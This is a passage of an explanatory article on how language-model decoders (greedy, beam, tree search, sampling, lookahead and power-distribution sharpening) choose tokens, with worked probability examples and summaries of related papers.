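# Maximizing the next token or the whole sequence in greedy, beam and tree decoding

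## How a language model's probabilities are turned into text

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Because it outputs only these probabilities, developers add a second procedure, the decoder, to produce text. The decoder uses the probabilities to choose a continuation, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such procedures, uses the term "decoding" for everything at this stage, as distinct from training and the wording of the user's request.

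The same model can produce different text under different decoders. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search and tree search look for a sequence that scores well as a whole, so the first token they choose may not be the most probable one. The horizon is the number of upcoming tokens that count towards the score. Researchers disagree about how much a longer horizon changes the character of a system whose underlying model has only learned to predict.

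### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are usually common words, parts of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of tokens before training by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most frequent pair is ab, so it is replaced with a new symbol d, giving dcddc. Then dc is replaced with e, giving ede. The same merging on a large body of English gives a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

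Given a prefix (the text so far), the network computes one raw score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with four possible continuations of "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Every real vocabulary also includes an end marker, which gets a probability at each step like any other token. The text is complete once the decoder chooses it.

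*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) stresses that a model outputs a whole probability distribution over possible next tokens, and that picking one token from it is a separate decision with its own criterion. The common description of the model as "predicting the best next word" is therefore inaccurate.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of any complete text, through the chain rule of probability:

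P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Because this product becomes tiny for long sequences, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, so the more probable sequence is the one whose sum is closer to zero.

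A language model has to compute a text's probability one token at a time, because there are too many possible texts to list a probability for each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Aboulalaâ counts about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Computing the probability of any one of them takes only a hundred next-token distributions.

The most probable first token may not begin the most probable text. Suppose a model's reply to a message is either "Thanks" alone, with probability 0.40, or "The" followed by "cat", "dog" or "fox", with a combined probability of 0.60.

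| Reply | First token | Second word, given the first | Sequence probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.40 | none | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| The cat | 0.60 | 0.367 | 0.22 | −1.514 |
| The dog | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| The fox | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.18 | −1.715 |

The end marker always follows a complete reply, so it doesn't change the reply's probability. "The" is the more likely opening, at 0.60, but three replies share that probability and none of them reaches 0.40. The mode, or most probable whole text, is "Thanks", at 0.40.

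### Training on text that already exists

Developers first train a network on a very large body of text, and a network with only this training is called a base model. At each position in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over all positions.

At position ten, the network receives the nine tokens that actually come before it in the text, even if it gave one of them a probability of one in a million. Jurafsky and Martin and others call this practice of continuing from the true text, instead of from the network's own guesses, teacher forcing. Because the whole text exists beforehand, one pass through the network can handle all its positions at once, whereas generating text takes a separate pass for each new token.

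Training does not push a model towards an opening that makes the rest of the reply easier to predict. Suppose the replies in the training text occur in exactly the proportions of the table. A model that gives 0.60 to "The" and 0.40 to "Thanks" has an average loss of 0.673 (in natural logarithms) at the first token. The rest of the reply is perfectly predictable after "Thanks", but it is hard to predict which of the three animals will follow "The". The average loss at the second word, over all replies, is therefore 0.657. If the model instead gives each opening 0.50, the first loss rises to 0.693 and the second stays at 0.657, because six in ten replies in the training text still begin with "The" and the model still has to predict the animal.

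The two losses add up to 1.330, which by the chain rule is also the average negative log of the sequence probabilities in the table. Baptista and colleagues show that the gap between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one splits exactly into next-token gaps, each averaged over true prefixes. Fitting every next token is therefore the same objective as fitting whole texts.

This account holds for base models, but most models that people use have gone through further training. Instruction tuning applies the same loss to chosen pairs of requests and answers, so the prefix still comes from a fixed text. Reinforcement learning trains on a reward for complete responses, and as Baptista and colleagues note, the model must generate those responses during training. What it writes early in a response therefore affects its later score. Some of the training text may also not be human.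 Forethought judges in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that the training of almost all current models probably includes synthetic data, meaning text that earlier models produced. This text is still fixed during training, but it reflects the patterns of another model's writing.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding computes the next-token distribution for the current prefix, appends the most probable token, and repeats until that token is the end marker or the text reaches a length limit. It never revises a token. In the example, it chooses "The" at 0.60 over the alternative at 0.40, then chooses "cat" at 0.367, then ends. "The cat" has a sequence probability of 0.22, a little over half that of the reply ruled out at the first step.

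The loss from greedy decoding can also come later and be smaller. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with three words and an end marker, where greedy decoding produces a text with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Taking the second-ranked token at the second step changes all the later distributions and produces a text with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054.

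Scoring every possible text and returning the best would solve this problem. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a ten-token text, there are 10⁴⁰ candidates to score, according to the same chapter, while greedy decoding computes 100,000 token scores.

### Beam search

Beam search sits between those two costs. It keeps several prefixes alive at once, and the number it keeps is the beam width, B.

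1. Score every possible first token and keep the B most probable.
2. Extend each kept prefix by every token in the vocabulary. Each extension gets the probability of its whole text so far, which is the prefix's probability times the new token's.
3. Keep the B best of all these extensions and drop the rest.
4. If a kept text ends in the end marker, set it aside as finished and continue with one place fewer in the beam.
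5. When no places remain, return the finished text with the highest score.

With a width of two, beam search keeps both openings after the first step, "The" at 0.60 and "Thanks" at 0.40. Their extensions are "Thanks" plus the end marker at 0.40, "The cat" at 0.22, "The dog" at 0.20 and "The fox" at 0.18. Beam search keeps the best two, setting the finished "Thanks" aside while it completes "The cat". It then compares 0.40 with 0.22 and returns "Thanks", the mode.

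None of these steps evaluates a prefix by what could follow it. Beam search found the better reply because it still had "Thanks" as a candidate when the probability of "The" was divided among three continuations. With a beam width of one, it keeps only one prefix at each step, which is the same as greedy decoding.

A wider beam does not guarantee finding the most probable reply either. Suppose a reply has three possible openings, with probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Each of the first two leads to ten equally likely replies, and the third always ends at once. The third is the most probable reply, at 0.30, but a beam of width two drops it at the first step and returns a reply with probability 0.036. A beam of width three would find it. Translation systems generally use widths between five and ten, according to Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Machine Translation*, and the computation grows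 in proportion to the width.

Each extra token multiplies a sequence's probability by a factor of at most one, so raw probability tends to favour short texts, and many implementations compensate for this. The rule in *Machine Translation* divides the log-probability by the number of words, which reverses the outcome in the example: "Thanks" scores −0.916 and "The cat" scores −1.514 / 2 = −0.757. If the end marker counts towards the length, "Thanks" scores higher again, by −0.458 to −0.505. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses a gentler rule, dividing by the length to the power 0.75, and on word counts "The cat" then scores slightly higher, −0.900 to −0.916. Beam search searches for the mode only when it uses the raw score. With a length rule it searches for the text with the best adjusted score, and small details such as the exponent or whether the end marker counts can change which reply it returns.

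The term "beam search" is not always used the same way either. It usually means the five-step procedure above, whose width is the number of candidates kept, not the number of tokens it looks ahead. Baptista and colleagues use the term for a procedure that picks the next two tokens jointly, by their combined probability, and then moves along. This two-token lookahead also returns "Thanks" here, since "Thanks" plus the end marker has probability 0.40 and no other pair exceeds 0.22.

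### Tree search

Tree search treats the possible continuations as branches and spends its effort unevenly among them.

1. Start from the prefix.
2. Choose a branch to explore, favouring those that have scored well so far but leaving some room for untried ones.
3. Extend that branch, by a token or by a longer passage.
4. Score the result, and use the score to update the standing of every earlier branch on the path to it.
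5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out, then continue along the branch with the best standing.

Unlike beam search, tree search can return to a branch it had neglected. What it maximizes depends heavily on the chosen score. If the score is the model's own sequence probability and the budget covers all four replies, tree search returns "Thanks". If the score comes from a separate program that rewards any mention of a fox, tree search returns "The fox", the least probable of the four replies.

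### Plain sampling

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and continues until it draws the end marker, without maximizing anything. In a hundred runs of the example, we would expect about 40 replies of "Thanks", 22 of "The cat", 20 of "The dog" and 18 of "The fox". By the chain rule, these expected frequencies are exactly the sequence probabilities. Aboulalaâ emphasizes, rightly I think, that sampling one token at a time exactly reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts, even though choosing the most probable token at each step does not always find the most probable text.

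Aboulalaâ reports that chat systems in 2026 mostly sample, usually after adjusting the probabilities. The most common adjustment is temperature, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant below one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and as it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners do not use greedy decoding with large language models, while Wang and colleagues describe it as widely used and cite Google's report on its Gemini models. Presumably Jurafsky and Martin are thinking of conversation, and Wang and colleagues include benchmark tests, where a repeatable answer is convenient.

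### Where a horizon can sit

The answer to "how far ahead does the model look?" can differ depending on whether the question is about the training loss, the network's internal computation or the decoder.

Each term of a base model's training loss covers one token, and the terms add up to the negative log-probability of the whole text, so the loss can be described as covering either single tokens or the whole text. The prefixes come from the training text, so no prediction can change what the network has to predict later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), a post by a pseudonymous alignment writer, calls this training consequence-blind, but adds that this stops being true once models train on AI-generated text.

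A network's internal computation can prepare for tokens beyond the one it is predicting. While computing the probabilities of "The" and "Thanks", a network might already represent that an animal is likely to come up, either because this helps predict the current token or because later positions can reuse the result. Training encourages the second kind of preparation too, because all positions share the same parameters and, in the standard design, gradients from the loss at a later position also adjust the computation at earlier ones. janus points out that developers could block these gradients. How much trained networks prepare for later tokens is an empirical question, and writers still disagree about which of these properties "myopic" should name.

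The decoder's horizon is a design choice made after training. It is one token for greedy decoding and approximately the whole text for beam search with the raw score. For tree search, it extends as far as the text that the score covers. Plain sampling has no horizon because it has no score to maximize. With the same trained network, changing the decoder from greedy to a beam of width two changes the reply from "The cat" to "Thanks". The first token of the second reply is less probable by 0.20, but the reply as a whole is more probable by 0.18.

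Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, care whether a system will give up something now for a later gain, because that is the kind of system that can pursue goals. Some of them have therefore built tests for whether a system will act on incentives to influence its own environment. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* discusses these tests.

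## What the mathematics says about looking one token or many tokens ahead

A decoder can choose a less probable token now because the text after it will be more probable. Mathematicians study this kind of trade-off as a sequential decision problem, in which a system moves through a series of states, taking an action in each and receiving a reward for it.

### Decoding as a decision problem

The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the reward is the log-probability of that token given the prefix. Each action adds a token to the prefix, and decoding ends when the decoder chooses the end marker. The rewards for a text add up to its log-probability, so the text with the highest total reward is the mode.

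A discount factor, γ, sets how much the later rewards count:

score = log p(first token) + γ × log p(second token) + γ² × log p(third token) + …

With γ = 1, every token counts fully, so the best-scoring text is the mode. Maximizing the score at each step is greedy decoding when γ = 0, because only the next token counts. In the running example, the possible replies are "Thanks" (0.40), "The cat" (0.22), "The dog" (0.20) and "The fox" (0.18). The table gives the best score available after each opening.

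| Discount factor | Best score starting with "The" | Score of "Thanks" | First token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | −0.511 | −0.916 | The |
| 0.25 | −0.762 | −0.916 | The |
| 0.5 | −1.012 | −0.916 | Thanks |
| 1 (mode) | −1.514 | −0.916 | Thanks |

The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.40, although the model's probabilities are the same in every row.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats each decoding step as maximizing the token scores minus a penalty, and greedy decoding is the case with no penalty. Greedy decoding can also be described as maximizing a different quantity over the whole text. According to *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022), Meister and colleagues showed that greedy methods implicitly maximize the text's likelihood plus an extra term that favours locally best choices. How far ahead a decoder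 looks is therefore well defined only once the reward is fixed, and here the reward is the model's own log-probability.

### A one-token choice with a long horizon

The value function, V, gives the highest total log-probability that any completion can still add to a prefix. It is zero once the text has ended, and everywhere else it satisfies

V(prefix) = the maximum over tokens of [ log p(token | prefix) + V(prefix + token) ].

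Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, write the same recursion with probabilities in place of logarithms. They compute the values backwards from the end of the text, then generate forwards, choosing at each step the token with the highest sum of log-probability and value.

In the example, only the end marker can follow "Thanks", so V("Thanks") = 0. The best continuation of "The" is "cat", so V("The") = log 0.367 = −1.003. At the first step the two totals are

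- "Thanks": −0.916 + 0 = log 0.40
- "The": −0.511 − 1.003 = log 0.22

The decoder picks "Thanks" and then the end marker, which produces the mode. Like greedy decoding, it takes the highest-scoring token at each step. The only difference is that its score covers the rest of the text.

How far ahead a decoder looks therefore depends on the score it uses to choose tokens, not on how many tokens it chooses at once. A decoder that chooses one token at a time can still look far ahead if its score accounts for later tokens. A decoder that appends the most probable five-token phrase and ignores everything after it looks only five tokens ahead.

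The value function V is hard to compute in practice because the recursion visits every possible prefix. Li and Bertsekas use a small GPT model with a vocabulary of 50,258 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, which gives 50,258 to the power 1,024 possible contexts. Decoders for real models have to approximate V or do without it.

### Lookahead, rollout and beam search

The simplest approximation is K-step lookahead. The decoder scores every possible run of the next K tokens, assigns zero value to everything after them, appends the start of the best run and repeats. With K = 1 this is greedy decoding, and with K equal to the full length of the text it finds the most probable sequence.

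Li and Bertsekas give an example with three tokens, A, B and C, where a short lookahead fails. With one choice of numbers, A is followed by A with probability 0.6 or by B with 0.4, B is followed by A with 0.6 or by C with 0.4, and C is always followed by C. The text ends in A, and the decoder has to write ten more tokens. Greedy decoding writes ten As, which has probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The most probable sequence is B followed by nine Cs, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A two-step lookahead still starts with A, because AA has probability 0.36 and BC only 0.16. The decoder has to look four tokens ahead to choose B, because AAAA has probability 0.13 and BCCC still has 0.16.

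Li and Bertsekas propose rollout, which estimates the value of a prefix by completing the text with greedy decoding and taking the log-probability of the completion. In the three-token example, rollout from a single token also fails, because greedy decoding returns to A after B. Rollout from every pair of tokens succeeds, because greedy decoding continues from BC with Cs to the end. Li and Bertsekas prove that one-token rollout never produces a less probable text than greedy decoding.

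They measured the gain on 50 random Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had 100 states, and they could compute the most probable 100-step sequence exactly. Rollout closed roughly 60% to 90% of the gap in average per-step probability between the greedy sequence and the best one. More lookahead steps helped on average, and stopping each greedy completion after ten steps reduced the gain only slightly. They also report substantial gains over greedy decoding on 200-token texts from the GPT model, which was fine-tuned on the novels of James A. Michener. Nobody knows the most probable sequence for these texts, so the remaining gap is unknown.

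Beam search compares prefixes only by the reward they have collected so far, without estimating V. In the earlier example with three openings, a beam of width two dropped the opening with the lowest reward so far and so missed the best reply, even though that opening had a value of zero, the highest possible.

A longer lookahead can also make the result worse. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, construct examples of this for any two lookahead lengths shorter than the text. In the smallest version, a text has three tokens, each a or b, and only four texts are possible.

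| Text | Sequence probability |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.408 |
| abb | 0.102 |
| bba | 0.240 |
| bbb | 0.250 |

Greedy decoding starts with a (0.51 against 0.49) and goes on to produce aaa, the most probable sequence. A two-step lookahead compares aa at 0.408 with bb at 0.49, starts with b, and ends with bbb at 0.250. It fails because bb is a likely pair whose probability is split between two endings at the third step, which the lookahead doesn't reach. Li and Bertsekas also found rare failures of this kind in their random chains.

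### When lookahead gives the best output

So far "best" has meant most probable as a whole. Trauger and Tewari consider a family of goals that includes this one. They slide a window of N tokens along the output and the correct text and count the positions where the windows differ, which they call the N-gram Hamming loss. When N is the full length, there is only one window, so a single wrong token makes the whole output count as wrong. When N = 1, the loss is the number of wrong tokens.

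The output with the lowest expected loss is the one whose windows have the highest total probability. That is the mode for whole-text windows, but it may be a different text for single tokens, as in the running example if the one-word reply is padded with a blank. The mode, "Thanks", is wrong at each of the two positions with probability 0.60, for an expected loss of 1.20. The greedy reply, "The cat", is wrong with probability 0.40 at the first position and 0.78 at the second, for a slightly lower loss of 1.18. A bare "The" would have a still lower loss of 1.00, although the model never produces it.

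Trauger and Tewari then assume that the model's next-token probabilities are correct and that no two candidates tie. Under these assumptions, they prove that lookahead decoding is optimal for this loss exactly when, at every step, it appends the next tokens of the loss-minimizing text, for all inputs except a set with probability zero. For beam search, they relax the condition so that these tokens need only be among the top B candidates. Checking the condition for a particular model requires already knowing the optimal text. Trauger and Tewari take this condition to mean that these decoders are greedy algorithms and fail where greedy algorithms are known to fail.

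Simulations measured how often lookahead decoders miss the optimum, using random Markov chains with two to eight states, texts of two to eight tokens, and 200 chains for each setting. Each setting has fewer than 17 million possible texts, so the optimum could be found by trying them all. On single-token loss, lookahead decoders were wrong about 10% of the time even in the easiest case, with short texts and very uneven probabilities. They did better on whole-text loss. Ties added some noise, so a decoder that searches the whole text, which can't be wrong, was still counted as wrong in up to 3.5% of trials.

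These error rates come from random chains rather than language, so they are weak evidence of how often greedy decoding misses a real model's most probable sequence. They do show that such failures are common even in chains that weren't designed to cause them.

If the goal is to reproduce the distribution of human text, the ranking of decoders reverses. Trauger and Tewari measure how well a decoder does this with cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability it gives to the true texts. Plain sampling is optimal for every distribution. Any deterministic decoder has infinite cross-entropy unless only one text is possible, because it gives zero probability to texts that do occur. Sampling at a temperature other than one matches the true distribution only when that distribution is uniform or deterministic.

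### The cost of finding the mode

Trauger and Tewari prove that no decoder can always find the mode quickly if it only has access to next-token probabilities. If every token is equally likely at every step, a decoder that is right for all models has to check nearly every probability in the tree of possible texts, because one of any two unchecked alternatives after the same prefix might have a higher probability than the rest. This takes at least V^L − 1 queries for a vocabulary of size V and texts of length L. A real network returns the probabilities of all next tokens in one run, which divides the number of queries by V, but the number is still far too large to be practical.

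Access to the inside of the model doesn't remove the problem. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the mode is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of puzzles for which nobody has found one. Their proof builds a model out of a logic puzzle with m yes-or-no variables:

1. The model writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The bits are a proposed solution.
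2. If the bits solve the puzzle, the model ends the text. The text has probability 2⁻ᵐ.
3. If they don't, the model writes one more random symbol and then ends. Each such text has probability 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹.

Any solution is twice as probable as any non-solution (1/8 versus 1/16 with three variables), so if the puzzle has a solution, the most probable text contains one. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, since checking a proposed solution is easy, but finding the most probable text means solving the puzzle. Pachet and Roy contrast this with Markov models that have a manageable number of states, where the backward recursion for V is fast. A general language model's prefix can't be summarized by such a small set of states.

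An older result covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a fixed-size internal state. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, studied a simple kind with one layer. They asked whether any text exceeds a given probability, and found three levels of difficulty:

- For an arbitrary network, no algorithm can always answer. Chen and colleagues built networks that simulate any computer program and have a text above the threshold only if the program eventually stops.
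- If the probabilities of all finite texts sum to one, a method exists. It lists texts one by one until it finds one above the threshold or the remaining probability is too small to contain one. No computable formula limits how long the most probable text can be, however.
- If the text may be no longer than some polynomial in the size of the network, the problem is NP-complete. Even approximating the best probability to any desired accuracy is infeasible in polynomial time, unless P = NP.

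The first two results depend on hidden states that can store numbers of any length, which physical computers can't do, and every deployed system limits the length of its output. The third result and Pachet and Roy's are more relevant in practice.

These are all worst-case results about models that researchers designed to be difficult to search. A search can discard a prefix once it is less probable than the best finished text, because adding tokens never raises a probability. In the running example, once the search has found "Thanks" at 0.40, it can discard "The cat" at 0.22. Trained models give most of their probability to a few tokens at many steps, so discarding prefixes this way can remove much of the tree, and exact search has been possible for some translation models.

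### When greedy decoding finds the mode

If the mode has a probability above one half, greedy decoding finds it. Every prefix of the mode is at least as probable as the mode itself, so at each step the mode's next token has a conditional probability above one half, and no other token can exceed it. The threshold can't be lower. For every probability up to one half, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) constructs a model whose mode has that probability but where a trap token at the first step diverts greedy decoding. In the running example, the mode has probability 0.40 and the trap token is "The".

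This condition is plausible for short factual answers, where a well-trained model may put nearly all its probability on one reply. It is harder to meet for longer texts. For the probability of the whole text to stay above one half, the average probability per token (as a geometric mean) must be about 0.933 for a ten-token text and 0.9965 for a 200-token text. A model will rarely come close to this when answering an open question, because the answer can be worded in many acceptable ways.

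Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, offer a condition that doesn't require a dominant text. They call it "diminishing distance with more commons". Take any two prefixes of the same length and append the same token to both. The gap between their scores must not grow:

|u(y + token) − u(z + token)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|

Here u is any score for a text, such as its probability. Shin and colleagues also assume that adding tokens after the end marker never raises u, and that the scores of the greedy text and the best text differ by at most a small amount ε where the two first diverge. They prove that greedy decoding then reaches at least 1 − ε of the best score, and they suggest that this explains why it works so well in practice.

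Sequence probabilities fail the condition in the running example. "The" and "Thanks" have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a gap of 0.20. Adding the end marker to both changes the probabilities to 0 and 0.40, which doubles the gap. More generally, if two prefixes of the same length are equally probable, the right-hand side is zero, so every possible next token must have the same probability after both. Ordinary text doesn't meet this requirement, because the next word depends heavily on what came before.

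Shin and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that two outputs with the same ending give a reader similar experiences. That is reasonable for a reader's satisfaction, but it doesn't carry over to probability. They also measured the distance between the embeddings of paired question-and-answer texts from two datasets. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, in this case Llama3-8B-Instruct. The average distance fell as the texts shared more final tokens, but they averaged the embeddings over all tokens in a text, which probably brings texts with shared tokens closer together anyway. They didn't test sequence probabilities. Good benchmark results don't show that greedy decoding finds the most probable sequence either, since a greedy answer can be correct without being the most probable one.

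### Models trained on final outcomes

Reinforcement learning offers another way to get a long horizon, which is to build the value function into the model's next-token probabilities during training. Developers reward complete responses and often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the exact solution of this training problem:

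new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to one. The formula applies to whole responses, but the chain rule turns it into one for single tokens. The new probability of a token is proportional to its old probability times the average of exp(reward / β) over everything the old model might write after it. The logarithm of that average works as a value function.

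Suppose a grader gives −1 to any reply that mentions an animal and 0 to any other, with β = 1. "Thanks" keeps its weight of 0.40, and the weight of "The" falls from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.368 = 0.221. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36. "The" becomes less likely only because of the words that follow it. Greedy decoding on the trained model now returns "Thanks". The decoder still maximizes the model's log-probability one token at a time, but the trained model and decoder together account for a reward given at the end of the reply.

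This argument applies exactly to the ideal solution and only approximately to real systems. One reason is that the value in the formula is an average over continuations, whereas a true maximizer would use the best one. For example, one of two equally likely openings might lead to a reward of 1 in one case out of a hundred and 0 otherwise, while the other always leads to 0.5. With β = 1, the trained model gives the second opening more weight, 1.65 to 1.02. With β = 0.05, it gives the first about 220 times as much weight as the second. The first is the far-sighted choice, because a system that can pick its own continuation would get the full reward.

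Greedy decoding can still miss the trained model's most probable reply. If every reply earns the same reward, training changes nothing, and greedy decoding returns "The cat" as before. Although training optimizes the reward of whole replies, greedy decoding still picks one token at a time and need not maximize the probability of the whole sequence.

Real networks can't always represent the ideal solution either. Even for a reward as simple as "the text ends after exactly L tokens", the value depends on the total probability of all continuations that do so. Pachet and Roy prove that computing this total is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can only approximate such values, and how well it does so on requests unlike those in its training has to be measured.

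The horizon also extends only as far as the reward. If the grader scores one response, the formula gives no weight to what the user does afterwards or to later turns of the conversation. A developer can extend the horizon to a whole task by rewarding its outcome, without changing the decoder. Huang and colleagues study the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability, for which the formula yields a power distribution over whole texts.

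## Why sharpening whole sequences favours predictable continuations

A decoder can favour probable texts without always returning the most probable one. It does this by sharpening the model's distribution, which makes likely outputs likelier and unlikely ones rarer, and then sampling from the result. It can sharpen the distribution over each next token or over whole texts. The two methods give different results, and how much they differ depends on how predictable the text after each token is.

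### Why the horizon doesn't matter for plain sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) starts from the fact that plain sampling already reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts. Looking ahead would change nothing, because the probabilities of all possible continuations of any token add up to one. In the running example, the end marker has probability one after "Thanks", and the probabilities of the three animals add up to one after "The". If these probabilities are squared, the end marker still has 1, but the three animals add up to only 0.336. So once a decoder sharpens, it matters whether it takes the continuations into account.

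### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Token-level temperature raises every next-token probability to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one, at each step. An exponent of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. The power distribution applies the exponent to complete texts and rescales only once:

P_α(text) = P(text)^α / (sum of P(text′)^α over all possible texts′)

With α = 1, token-level temperature and the power distribution both leave the model's distribution unchanged. With α = 2, token-level temperature gives the openings weights of 0.60² = 0.36 and 0.40² = 0.16, so "Thanks" gets 0.16 / 0.52, or about 31%. The power distribution squares the four sequence probabilities, giving 0.1600, 0.0484, 0.0400 and 0.0324. These add up to 0.2808, so "Thanks" gets 0.16 / 0.2808, or about 57%.

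| Reply | Unsharpened | Token-level, α = 2 | Whole sequence, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 40.0% | 30.8% | 57.0% |
| The cat | 22.0% | 27.7% | 17.2% |
| The dog | 20.0% | 22.9% | 14.2% |
| The fox | 18.0% | 18.6% | 11.5% |

Token-level sharpening has made the most probable reply less likely. Karan and Du attribute the mismatch to the order of summing and exponentiating. Token-level temperature adds the probabilities of the three animal replies before squaring, (0.22 + 0.20 + 0.18)² = 0.36, while the power distribution squares each probability before adding, 0.22² + 0.20² + 0.18² = 0.1208.

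Squaring an outcome's probability gives the chance that two independent draws both produce it, so we can sample from the power distribution at α = 2 by drawing pairs of complete replies until a pair matches. Out of 10,000 pairs, we would expect 1,600 to be "Thanks" twice. In another 3,600, both replies would begin with "The", but only 1,208 of those pairs would name the same animal. To sample with token-level temperature, we instead draw pairs of first tokens until a pair matches, keep that token, then do the same for the second token. Mismatched animals no longer make "The" less likely, because we redraw only the animal.

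Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) show in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart, even for texts of two tokens. If a hundred equally likely nouns could follow "The" in this example, token-level temperature at α = 2 would still give "The" 69%, while the power distribution would give it about 2%.

### From sampling to maximizing

As the exponent α grows, token-level temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that the power distribution, in the same limit, puts all its probability on the most probable text, or shares it among the texts that tie for most probable.

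| α | "Thanks", token-level | "The cat", token-level | "Thanks", whole sequence | "The cat", whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 22% | 40% | 22% |
| 2 | 31% | 28% | 57% | 17% |
| 4 | 16% | 39% | 84% | 8% |
| 8 | 4% | 58% | 99% | 1% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Under the power distribution, "Thanks" becomes a more likely opening than "The" at an exponent of about 1.59. Below that, the higher original probability of "The" outweighs the uncertainty about what follows it.

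### The suffix-entropy formula

Tomihari and Sato derive an exact expression for the gap between the two kinds of sharpening. Take a prefix and a candidate next token a. Under the power distribution, the weight of a is the sum of P(text)^α over every text that begins with the prefix and then a. The chain rule splits each of these probabilities into one factor for the prefix, one for a, and one for the suffix, meaning everything after a. The prefix factor is the same for all candidates and cancels, which leaves

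weight of a = p(a)^α × (sum of q_a(z)^α over all suffixes z)

Here p(a) is the model's next-token probability and q_a(z) is the probability it gives to the suffix z after a. Token-level temperature uses p(a)^α alone. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove the same decomposition in *Scalable Power Sampling* and point out that the two rules give the same probabilities for the last token, where no suffix remains. In the running example, both give "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27% after "The", so the rules differ only on the first token.

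The sum over suffixes can be rewritten as an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(q) = log(sum of q(z)^α over all z) / (1 − α)

It is zero when one suffix is certain and log n when n suffixes are equally likely. As α approaches one it becomes the more familiar Shannon entropy, the average negative log-probability. For any two candidate tokens a and b, Tomihari and Sato's formula is then

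(odds of a over b, whole sequence) / (odds of a over b, token-level) = exp((1 − α) × (H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b)))

In the example, let a be "Thanks" and b be "The". The suffix after "Thanks" is certain, so its entropy is 0. After "The", the squared probabilities sum to 0.336, so the entropy is −log 0.336 = 1.092. The formula gives exp((1 − 2) × (0 − 1.092)) = 2.98. Computed directly, the odds of "Thanks" against "The" are 0.16 / 0.1208 = 1.32 under the power distribution and 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44 under token-level temperature, and their ratio is also about 2.98. The animals are almost equally likely, so the correction is close to three, the number of animals.

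Because 1 − α is negative, the token with the less predictable suffix loses weight. A whole-sequence objective therefore chooses the present token partly for how predictable the text after it will be. Rearranging the formula shows when this overturns a preference. A token b that is less probable than a gets more weight under the power distribution if

log(p(a) / p(b)) < ((α − 1) / α) × (H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b))

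For "The" against "Thanks" at α = 2, the left side is log 1.5 = 0.405 and the right side is 0.5 × 1.092 = 0.546, so sharpening favours "Thanks".

Tomihari and Sato checked the formula on an artificial distribution with 64 possible first tokens, whose probabilities fell off roughly as word frequencies do, and 256 possible suffixes after each. They computed both kinds of sharpening exactly for exponents from 1.1 to 8, and the formula matched the results for every pair of tokens, including pairs where the preference reversed. This confirms the algebra and shows that reversals can occur even when no token has a single certain continuation. It doesn't show how often they happen in real language models.

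### What counts as predictable

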